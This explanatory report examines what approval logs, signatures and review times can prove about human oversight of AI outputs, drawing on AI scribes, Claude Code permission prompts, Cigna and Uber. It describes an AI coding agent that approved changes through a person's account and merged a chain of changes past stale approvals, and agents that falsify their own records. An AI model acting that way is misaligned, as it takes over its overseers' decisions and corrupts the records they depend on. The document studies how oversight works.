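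Wording also affects whether an entry can be checked. Berdahl and colleagues distinguished entries that imply an observable act from those that do not. "Lungs clear to auscultation" implies that the physician used a stethoscope, whereas a physician could write "respirations unlabored" after a glance from the doorway. For 16% of the body systems in the notes, there was nothing an observer could have confirmed or refuted. In the benefits office, "reviewed" does not imply an observable act either. An entry that names an act can still be false. The Copenhagen checklist asked whether the team had introduced themselves, and nurses ticked this item in 43 operations, although the researchers heard introductions in three.

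It is not possible to tell from these studies how many false entries came from false memory, because nobody asked the physicians or nurses what they remembered before showing them the recording. Payment could also explain false entries in the United States, where federal rules have tied reimbursement to documentation since 1995 and so reward longer notes. Payment under these rules cannot explain all of them, since the rules do not apply to a Danish surgical checklist.

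Habit fits several details better than fading memory does. Each emergency physician's notes were about equally accurate at both hospitals, as expected if physicians kept the same routines. Scribes helped with almost every note at one hospital and none at the other, yet the supported share was similar, at 37% with scribes and 40% without for symptoms, and 54% with and 53% without for examinations. If physicians' fading memories had caused most of the errors, a scribe's help should have reduced them. The study was too small to settle this, and the two hospitals may have differed in other ways.

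The pattern of unsupported examinations also suggests that templates caused more of the errors than false memory did. Memory tends to fill gaps with usual steps, but in patients with abdominal complaints, observers confirmed only six of 33 documented ear, nose and throat examinations, so physicians had few real ones on which to base a false memory. A template that inserts normal findings for the whole body would easily produce this pattern. False memory may have played a larger part in less frequent errors, such as the eight unsupported heart and lung examinations in the same group of patients, because those examinations were routine and physicians could have believed they had done them.

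### Signing what an AI system drafted

Clinicians now also sign text they did not write. In a study by Biro and colleagues, published in April 2025, primary care physicians worked with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. A summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies a group of about 20.

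The result shows how often errors remain after a physician approves a draft, but not how many of the physicians looked for them. If they all checked carefully and still caught only a third of the errors, an investigator who initially thought it 50% likely that a message had been checked would lower that estimate only to 40% after finding an error in it.

Clinicians in ordinary practice appear more active. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots they used few of the AI-drafted replies, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before they were sent. Such editing is compatible with the high rate of missed errors, because a physician can shorten a reply and make its tone warmer without correcting a wrong fact.

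There are more detailed figures for AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot in 2024 with 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis. The physicians assessed 356 drafts from their own visits and found omissions in 18%, invented information in 11.5%, and errors with a potential for serious harm in 5.3%. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

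The software vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. The median physician edit changed 9% of the words, and 143 notes (14.9%) entered the record unchanged. Those 143 may still have been read, since physicians had found nothing to criticise in 68% of the drafts they assessed, so many notes needed no correction. If serious errors were as common among the unedited notes as in the assessed sample, about eight of the 143 would contain one. The number should be lower if physicians read the notes carefully, but the study did not assess those notes separately. Individual physicians' average edits ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words, which could reflect differences in care, taste or how well the software suited their specialty.

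The content of clinicians' edits is more informative than their extent. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 713 edits in 200 notes by 73 clinicians at another Californian hospital system. Tests, procedures or other orders accounted for 40% of the edits, symptoms for 30%, medication for 27% and style for only 7%. In one edit, a clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with a dose of 500 mg. Such a correction shows that the clinician read that sentence and compared it with something they knew, which a signature cannot show. But the study included only notes with edits, so it cannot be used to estimate how often clinicians sign without reading.

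Additions and deletions may also differ as evidence of checking. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, which covered 248 drafts, clinicians added a median of 50 words per draft and deleted a median of zero, so they were evidently willing to supply what was missing. The lack of deletions could mean that the drafts contained few false statements, or that clinicians noticed false statements less often than omissions. However, *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. It also gives the best evidence that review can work, citing a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made with speech recognition.

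AI drafts are not necessarily less accurate than the notes they replace. Physicians found invented information in 11.5% of the drafts at Davis, and nearly half of the ordinary notes at the Veterans Affairs clinics contained something that reviewers could not verify. The comparison is loose because independent reviewers had transcripts of the Veterans Affairs visits, while the Davis physicians judged drafts about their own visits, typically about four hours later.

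That difference also affects what a signature on an AI-drafted note can mean. Unlike the benefits officer, who can open the payslips, a physician without a recording of the visit has no evidence independent of the AI system except their own memory, test results and other documents. If the draft says that the patient denied chest pain and the physician no longer remembers asking, they cannot tell whether the sentence is true, however carefully they read it.

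## What computer logs of approvals can and cannot show

Software writes an event log while the reviewer works, so the log does not depend on the reviewer's memory or honesty. But each entry records only an event on a computer, so the benefits officer's supervisor still has to infer whether the officer compared the payslips with the recommendation.

### What each entry supports

An approval log may hold eight kinds of entry:

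| Entry | What the supervisor can infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Somebody or something used the officer's account | Whether it was the officer |
| Time | When the approval reached the system | When the officer made the decision |
| Output version | Which draft of the recommendation the approval covers | Whether the officer read that draft or an earlier one |
| Evidence displayed | The officer could have seen the payslips | Whether the officer looked at them |
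| Items opened | Somebody using the account called up the payslips | Whether they took in the amounts |
| Time spent | The longest the officer can have looked at the page in that system | How much of that time went on reading |
| Edits | The officer probably read the passage they changed | Whether they compared it, or the rest, with evidence |
| Decision | The account approved or rejected the output | The reasons, doubts and conditions behind the decision |

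Many approval logs contain only a few details. GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, records the account, the time, the version and the decision for each approval.

The identity recorded in an approval log has become less informative now that AI agents work through people's accounts. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied the records of Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. The company required a colleague's approval before anyone merged a change into the main version of its code. Its records showed a valid approval for all 263 changes merged between 3 and 16 October 2026, excluding routine updates by a bot. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an AI coding agent using Manji's account.

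In some of these cases the agent was passing on Manji's decision, and in others it had decided for itself. Manji kept no record of which was which, so nobody can now establish who decided on each of the 71 changes, and 71 is not a count of changes that no person reviewed. Manji could tell that an agent had submitted the approvals only by matching them with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions, which the software deletes after about 30 days.

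An approval can also become attached to something the reviewer never saw. On the startup's protected branches, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals in under three weeks because the code had changed after the reviewer approved it. Where this protection was off, an agent merged a chain of seven changes in 58 seconds. Each merge altered the next change in the chain, so six of the seven approvals named versions that the agent had just replaced. The same could happen in the benefits office if the AI system redrafted a refusal after the officer had approved it. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that when an organisation stores approvals apart from the workflow that acts on them, nothing ties what the reviewer saw to what the system then does.

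A record of what a user was shown is sometimes most useful as evidence that the user could not have made an informed check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents working with users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt gave the user too little information, typically by showing a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. If the log shows that the user saw only the command, a supervisor can tell that the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge it.

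The log entry for a decision may leave out the reviewer's conditions. An engineer at Bashi AI approved two changes on the condition that somebody fix a misleading figure, but GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes went into the main version without the fix. A label such as "verified" can be just as uninformative. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the label should never stand alone, and that a record should identify who or what did the verifying and on what evidence.

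### Opened without being read, checked without being logged

A log of opened documents can make a failed check look like a good one. It would have done so for most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the first life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues. An officer who opened both copies of the payslip without noticing the duplication would leave the same entries as one who noticed it but forgot to act.

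A log can also make a careful reviewer look careless, because people do some of their checking outside the system. When Manji asked the startup's two other engineers which reviews had mattered, both described checking a change against something other than the code on screen. One of them ran a test five times on their own computer and it failed three times, although the automatic check on GitHub had passed. An approval entry has no field for such work. Similarly, an officer in the benefits office might phone the employer or compare the figure with paper payslips.

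When some checks go unlogged, a missing log entry loses more of its value as evidence than a recorded entry does. Suppose officers check half of their files, and also open the payslips in 30% of the files they do not check. If they do all their checking on screen, a log entry showing that the payslips were opened raises the probability of a check from 50% to 77%, and a missing entry lowers it to zero. If they do a quarter of their checks on paper or by phone, an entry still raises the probability to 71%, but a missing entry lowers it only to 26%. A supervisor who treated every missing entry as a missing check would be wrong about one time in four.

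### Sealed records

An organisation can use cryptography to protect a log against undetected changes. In one common method, software computes a hash of each entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Each entry also contains the previous entry's hash, so editing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The owner of the log could still rebuild the whole chain, so an outside party needs to hold a copy of a recent hash.

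Sealing can show that nobody altered a record after the software wrote it, but not that the record was true when it was written. If the officer clicked "reviewed and approved" without opening anything, the seal would preserve the false statement. Sealing also would not have corrected the test results at Bashi AI, where a script looked up the wrong status and recorded four changes as having passed their tests. Three had failed, and the fourth had no test that started before the merge.

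A sealed log may also be incomplete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the invented example of a firm whose AI agent keeps a sealed log of the emails it sends. The log contains three emails, and every entry passes the cryptographic test, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four from the same account. Nothing in the agent's log could have revealed the fourth. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the records that agent software keeps about its own actions. A hash chain over those records flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged them all.

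A claim such as "an officer reviews every refusal" is easier to refute than to support, because one refusal that clearly had no review refutes it. To support it, an auditor needs a complete list of refusals from a source that the reviewing office does not control, and evidence of a review for each one. Even with those records, as Zhao notes, the auditor would not know what the approver understood.

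### Approval rates in Claude Code

Some of the largest published figures on approvals come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, the agent asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts in early 2026, and warned that people who click "approve" so often stop paying close attention. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

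The rise from 93% to 97% does not show that users became less careful, because the prompts may also have changed. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting the agent run certain commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Commands that run under such rules need no approval, so they are not counted. Better models may also have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. Users did reject 39% of the agent's plans, but some may have wanted a different plan, so this figure does not measure how often they caught a mistake.

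Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice a bad command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. It calls them professional testers but does not report how much programming experience they had. They worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

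The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%). Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused 137 (15%) of the commands that the classifier blocked and approved the other 800. They refused only six (5%) of the 116 that it allowed, so 110 were caught by neither. In this test, adding a person's approval to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

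Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could plausibly explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it replaced permission prompts with the classifier as the default for most subscribers. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so programmers at work might be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them more likely to refuse. The classifier's 89% may not hold in real work either. Anthropic reported in its earlier article that the version then in use missed 17% of 52 real actions in which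 the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In both articles, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when the stakes for important systems are high.

### What an approval is worth

The value of an approval depends on how many bad outputs reviewers catch. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them bad, and reviewers never reject a good one. The middle two rows below use the catch rates from Anthropic's test for illustration. They are not estimates for benefit refusals, where a duplicated payslip would probably be harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command.

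| Share of bad outputs caught | Bad outputs rejected | Approval rate | Share of approved outputs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 2.0% |
| 13.6% | 2.7 | 99.7% | 1.7% |
| 89% | 17.8 | 98.2% | 0.2% |
| All | 20 | 98.0% | 0% |

If *b* is the share of outputs that are bad and *c* is the share of bad outputs that reviewers catch, the share of approved outputs that are still bad is *b*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *bc*). Approval multiplies the odds that an output is good by 1/(1 − *c*). If reviewers catch 13.6% of bad outputs, this factor is about 1.16, so an approved output is hardly more likely to be good than an unreviewed one. If they catch 89%, the factor is about 9.

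The approval rate is nearly the same in every row. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of the bad outputs approve 99.7% of all outputs, and perfect reviewers approve 98%. A reviewer who rejected 20 outputs at random would also approve 98%, but would catch fewer than one of the 20 bad ones on average. So Claude Code's 97% approval rate does not by itself prove careless review, because perfect reviewers would also approve 97% if 3% of the prompts deserved refusal. The evidence that people miss dangerous commands comes from the test, in which the researchers knew which command was bad.

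An ordinary approval log doesn't show how many bad outputs reviewers miss. An organisation can estimate this by rechecking a sample of approved outputs or planting test errors. It also needs to know how many good outputs reviewers reject. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are bad, reviewers who catch 89% of the bad ones and reject 5% of the good ones will turn away about 18 bad outputs and 49 good ones. Rejecting those 49 would hardly change the share of approved outputs that are bad, but in a benefits office each one could mean a delay for somebody.

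### What review time can rule out

A logged review time can rule out a check if it was too short for the check to be done. For example, an officer cannot open three payslips, read the amounts and add them up in four seconds. No review time, however long, can establish that the check took place, because a page can stay open unread. If there was enough time for the check, a shorter review is not necessarily a bad sign. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared ways of presenting an AI agent's requests to reviewers. When the evidence was organised into an account of what the action would cause, reviewers showed better understanding, decided faster and gave fewer unsafe approvals than when they saw the evidence alone, although the estimates were uncertain.

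A short time between approvals rules out a check only if the log covers the whole period in which the check could have happened. One of Bashi AI's engineers approved eight linked changes, totaling 1,325 lines, within ten minutes and wrote a review of several hundred characters for each. The time between approvals does not show whether the engineer had read the changes beforehand or relied on AI agents, which one of the two engineers said they used to draft reviews.

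Cigna, a US health insurer, has spent more than three years in a dispute over claim denials that its doctors approved in seconds. Its PxDx system checks whether the test or treatment on a claim is one that the company accepts for the diagnosis. If it is not, a company doctor signs the denial. Cigna (2025), in its answer to a lawsuit, denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but the dispute does not depend on whether the system counts as AI. Like the benefits officer, the doctors only had to approve a refusal that software had prepared.

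In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, citing internal documents, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

A low average review time does not rule out a few careful reviews, but it limits how many there can have been. If the average was 1.2 seconds, at most 2% of the claims could have received a full minute, even if the doctors spent no time on the rest. The number of denials sets a separate limit on review time. Company scorecards credited one doctor with 121,000 denials in January and February 2022. Even if that doctor had worked on nothing else for eight hours on each of the 41 weekdays, they would have had less than ten seconds per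 claim.

If the figures are right, the doctors could have read the medical records for at most a small fraction of the claims. They could still have reviewed briefer information. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. A doctor who received 50 claims with the same mismatch might also have judged it once and applied the judgement to all 50. That would check the rule quickly, but it would not reveal whether any of the 50 patients had an unusual reason for needing the test.

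Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California first ruled on the substance of their claims in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). A judge generally takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage. Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The judge rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but allowed three of the six patients to pursue claims about the review process.

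For the other three patients, the judge relied on a missing record to find that PxDx had not handled their claims. A medical officer at Cigna stated that every PxDx denial produced a separate letter to the patient, and that none of the three had such a letter on file. The patients offered no evidence to the contrary. The inference is sound if Cigna always sent and filed the letters, but the patients had alleged that the company routinely failed to disclose its use of PxDx.

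A third plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that lawyers were still questioning witnesses. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to ask the court to let them represent other Cigna customers. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027. At the end of August 2026, the 1.2-second figure was therefore still an allegation untested at trial.

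## What the law accepts as proof of human review

The judge in the Cigna case did not accept that an algorithm could decide claims as long as a medical director pushed a button. European law addresses the same problem through the EU's AI Act, which sets out what high-risk AI systems must record and who must oversee them, and through data protection law, where the test is whether a person took a meaningful part in a particular decision.

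### Logs and overseers under the AI Act

The Act divides its duties between providers, which develop a system or market it under their own name, and deployers, which use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For most systems, the article does not specify these events or mention what a reviewer looked at.

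The EU AI Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The log must contain at least the start and end times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if it is considered disproportionate.

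According to Recital 73 in the Act's preamble, it could be enough proof of the two separate checks for the system's logs to record them automatically. A log with two names and two confirmations might therefore satisfy the rule, although it would not show what either person compared or whether the second already knew the first one's conclusion. The nurses' double-checks at the Sydney children's hospital were almost never independent.

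Article 14 also requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Act explicitly names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a duty of awareness is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes in the design and the workplace. Awareness also has limited effects. In Skitka's flight simulation, teaching students about errors caused by automation bias reduced those errors but did not eliminate them.

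According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for providers. Six months would be long enough for the supervisor who questions the benefits officer after six weeks, but patients were still suing Cigna in 2026 over a review process that journalists exposed in 2023.

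### Which duties apply in December 2026

The duties in Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. It cites delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. For AI systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Older systems are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date, but public authorities and their providers must make even unchanged systems comply by 2 August 2030.

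If the benefits office were in the EU and had installed its system in 2026, it could therefore process refusals until the summer of 2030 without the logs or overseers that the Act requires, as long as the design stayed much the same. In the meantime, it would have a weaker duty, which is to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that this duty applies to providers and deployers, and that supervisory authorities have had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. In practice, those powers depend on each country having set up its authority.

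### Meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when a law authorises the decision. Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, so an organisation has a strong reason to say that somebody did.

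The article does not explain how much that person must do. Guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018 require more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also advise organisations to record how much humans are involved, and at what stage, when they assess a system's risks. But that record describes the process in general, so it would not show that the officer had considered the payslips in a particular file.

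In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has written the test into statute. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the amended part of the Data Protection Act that covers law enforcement, now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The general rules use the same test. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that these rules took effect on 5 February 2026, do not apply to earlier decisions, and replace a general ban with a more permissive system of safeguards.

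Those safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it or ask for a person to intervene. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. For other data, a British organisation now risks less by admitting that nobody meaningfully reviewed a decision, so it has less reason to present a routine click as a review. However, if an applicant asks for human intervention, the organisation may later have to show that a person genuinely reviewed the decision.

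*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO, covers how organisations can tell whether the new rules apply to their decisions. *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, from Chambers and Partners, summarises the test for employers as requiring active and genuine involvement by a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. The benefits officer clearly meets the last two conditions, since the refusal takes effect only after the officer clicks to approve it, and the officer can reject it. An approval alone cannot establish that the involvement was active and genuine, because that depends on what the officer did with the file.

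Many organisations seem to fall short of the test. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In a report on more than 30 employers, the regulator found that they often relied solely on automated recruitment tools without effective oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*.

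### What Uber could not show

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined a claim of human review in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers argued that the decisions were fully automated. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber answered that its software only flagged possible fraud and that two risk team employees then followed set protocols. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* reports that the company said this team, based in Kraków, had investigated every case manually.

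A lower court had accepted Uber's account in 2021, but the Court of Appeal rejected it because Uber had not shown that the employees' work was much more than a symbolic act. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before making its final decision. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) describes this as a rejection of the company's "human in the loop" defence.

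The ruling leaves open the possibility that the Kraków team studied each driver's trips carefully but left no proof that satisfied a judge. The proof the court found missing included conversations with drivers. These could have been a form of verification, because a driver's explanation would have been evidence from outside the fraud-detection software. Also missing were figures on how often the team restored an account afterwards, which would have shown that its review could change the outcome, but not how many wrongly flagged drivers it missed.

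The court also ordered Uber to give drivers access to the data behind the deactivations. In October 2023 a district court found that Uber had not complied in two drivers' cases and owed €584,000 in penalties, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* (2023).

*Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, CNIL, reports that CNIL's Dutch counterpart fined Uber €824,990,000 in 2026 for automated decisions about drivers. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily deactivated accounts over suspected fraud, and when it temporarily or permanently deactivated them over low customer ratings. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022.

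Uber disputes part of this. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m* reports that the company says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. The disagreement over permanent deactivations is about whether there was a human review at all. A reliable log of who confirmed each deactivation could do much to settle that, but it would have helped Uber much less in the 2023 case, where the issue was whether the human review had any substance.

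### Lawyers who vouch for AI-assisted filings

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who sign a filing in a US federal court certify that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their knowledge and after an inquiry that was reasonable in the circumstances. They do not have to describe the inquiry. Some judges have added requirements about AI. In May 2023 Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began to require lawyers to certify either that generative AI would draft no part of their filings or that a person would check what it drafted against printed law reports or traditional legal databases. Those sources are independent of the AI, but the lawyers were promising a future check rather than reporting a completed one.

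The best-known false certification comes from Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's New York lawsuit against an airline. In March 2023 the lawyer Peter LoDuca signed, under penalty of perjury, a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. His colleague Steven Schwartz had done the research and written the text. LoDuca had not read the cases. He told the court that he had relied on Schwartz, whom he had known for more than 25 years.

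Schwartz said he had not realised that ChatGPT could make up cases. He had asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. This did not verify the case, because the answer came from the system that had made the error, though he may have thought of it as a check. He had also told the court in writing that ChatGPT "supplemented" his research. Judge P. Kevin Castel found this misleading, because ChatGPT had been the only source of the filing's substantive arguments. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

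Neither lawyer claimed to remember reading the invented decisions in a law report, so the case is not an example of false memory. LoDuca's signature was wrong because he trusted a colleague, much as a second reviewer in the benefits office might trust the first. The falsehood was also unusually easy to expose, since the airline's lawyers could search for the cases and report that they did not exist. An applicant who receives a refusal letter, by contrast, may never learn that the office counted one payslip twice.

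### Named, able and authorised

These rules produce better evidence about the reviewer than about the review:

| Rule | What compliance can show | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12, for biometric matches | Who verified the match | What they compared |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People could understand, override and stop the system | Whether anyone looked for an error |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The overseer had competence, training, authority and support | Whether they used them on this file |
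| GDPR and UK law on automated decisions | A person could change the decision before it took effect | Which evidence they examined |
| US Rule 11 | A named lawyer vouched for a reasonable inquiry | What the inquiry consisted of |

The facts in the middle column do matter. An officer who lacks the authority to overturn a refusal cannot meaningfully review it, however carefully they read the payslips. If the file doesn't name the reviewer, a supervisor won't know whom to ask. But the officer who counted the duplicate payslip as genuine could have been trained, authorised and correctly named in the log.

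Advice on compliance can have the same gap. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns companies that an organisation chart does not prove oversight. It recommends evidence of a named reviewer, their authority to decide, the triggers for intervention, the escalation route and the procedure for abnormal system behaviour. A company could have all this evidence and still be unable to show that anyone compared an ordinary-looking output, such as the payslip summary, with its source.

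*Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the AI Act imposes the duty to keep logs separately from the duty to provide oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can formally meet the recording duty and still fail as evidence of oversight if nobody can work out from it how the recorded events relate to the question in dispute. In the payslip case, the log would have to show how the scans the officer opened relate to the $2,700 in the summary. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further and calls ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, times and errors insufficient for compliance when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. That is an interpretation of an article that does not yet apply, and a court could read the article more narrowly.

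UK and EU policy documents on AI in public services call for capable reviewers but leave organisations important choices about how to carry out and evaluate reviews, according to an analysis of 37 such documents in *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026). Yorke also had eight versions of a GPT-4o set-up sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic. Sending every answer with a score below 0.99 to a person would have meant reviewing 0.9% of answers in one version and 41.0% in another. An organisation using either version could truthfully say that people review every uncertain output.

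### The case for asking no more

Lawmakers have reasons to require a record of who reviewed a decision but not of what the reviewer checked. One is the extra work. Suppose the benefits officer had to spend a minute on each of the forty refusals writing down which documents they had compared. Unless the office hired more staff or accepted delays, that would leave five minutes instead of six for each file, and the officer would probably spend less time checking. The EU postponed even its present requirements partly because of the burden of complying with them.

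Detailed records also expose staff to surveillance. A log showing which page an officer read, and for how long, could help a wrongly refused applicant, but managers could use it to rank officers by speed. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up logging for its AI tools with Article 12 in mind. The logs identified the customer organisation but not the individual overseer. Identifying individuals, as the Act requires for biometric matches, would have meant changing the company's login and logging systems and might have conflicted with data privacy.

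A third objection is that staff may open documents just to create a log entry, without checking them. In the earlier example, officers checked half of their files and opened the payslips in 30% of the files they did not check, so an entry for opened payslips raised the probability of a check from 50% to 77%. If a new rule required officers to open the payslips every time, they might open them in 90% of the files they did not check. If they checked no more files than before, the same entry would then raise the probability only to 53%. There would be more entries, but each would be weaker evidence of a check. The rule could still prevent errors, because some officers might notice a duplicate once the scans were in front of them, but the log would be a poor guide to how many errors it prevented.

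A general rule about examining evidence is also hard to write, because the right check for a payslip differs from the right check for a face or a legal citation. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess effective oversight, which includes keeping overseers aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. It is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a training course took place than to confirm that an officer was alert on a given afternoon.

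These objections are strongest against a duty to prove that reviewers examined the evidence in every file. They have less force against requiring some examples and figures to show that the review could change a decision, which the Amsterdam court found missing. Uber could have supplied those without recording how long each employee in Kraków spent on a page.

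## Asking people what they checked after a failure

Records can show who approved a refusal and whether that person had the authority to reject it, but a supervisor usually has to ask them which documents they compared. By then the officer knows that the AI system was wrong, and may have read the incident timeline, talked to colleagues and begun to worry about blame. Psychologists use the term "post-event information" for anything a witness learns after an event that can alter their later account of it. They have mostly studied witnesses to crimes and accidents, so applying their results to the benefits office is an inference.

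### Learning how the case ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning it than before. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that established the idea. Students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Four other groups made the same estimates after reading a sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true, although it was false for three of those groups.

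Over six versions of the experiment, learning that an outcome had occurred raised the students' average estimate of its probability in all 24 comparisons, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points. In one version, the estimate for a British victory rose from 33.8% to 57.2%. Learning the outcome also affected which facts the students considered relevant. In one class, students who had read of a British victory rated the relevance of the British officers' slowness to learn caution at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.11. Similarly, the two identical payslips may now look like the most important thing in the file, although at the time they were one detail among many.

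When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they overestimated what they would have known without it. The outcome may therefore still influence an investigator who promises to disregard it.

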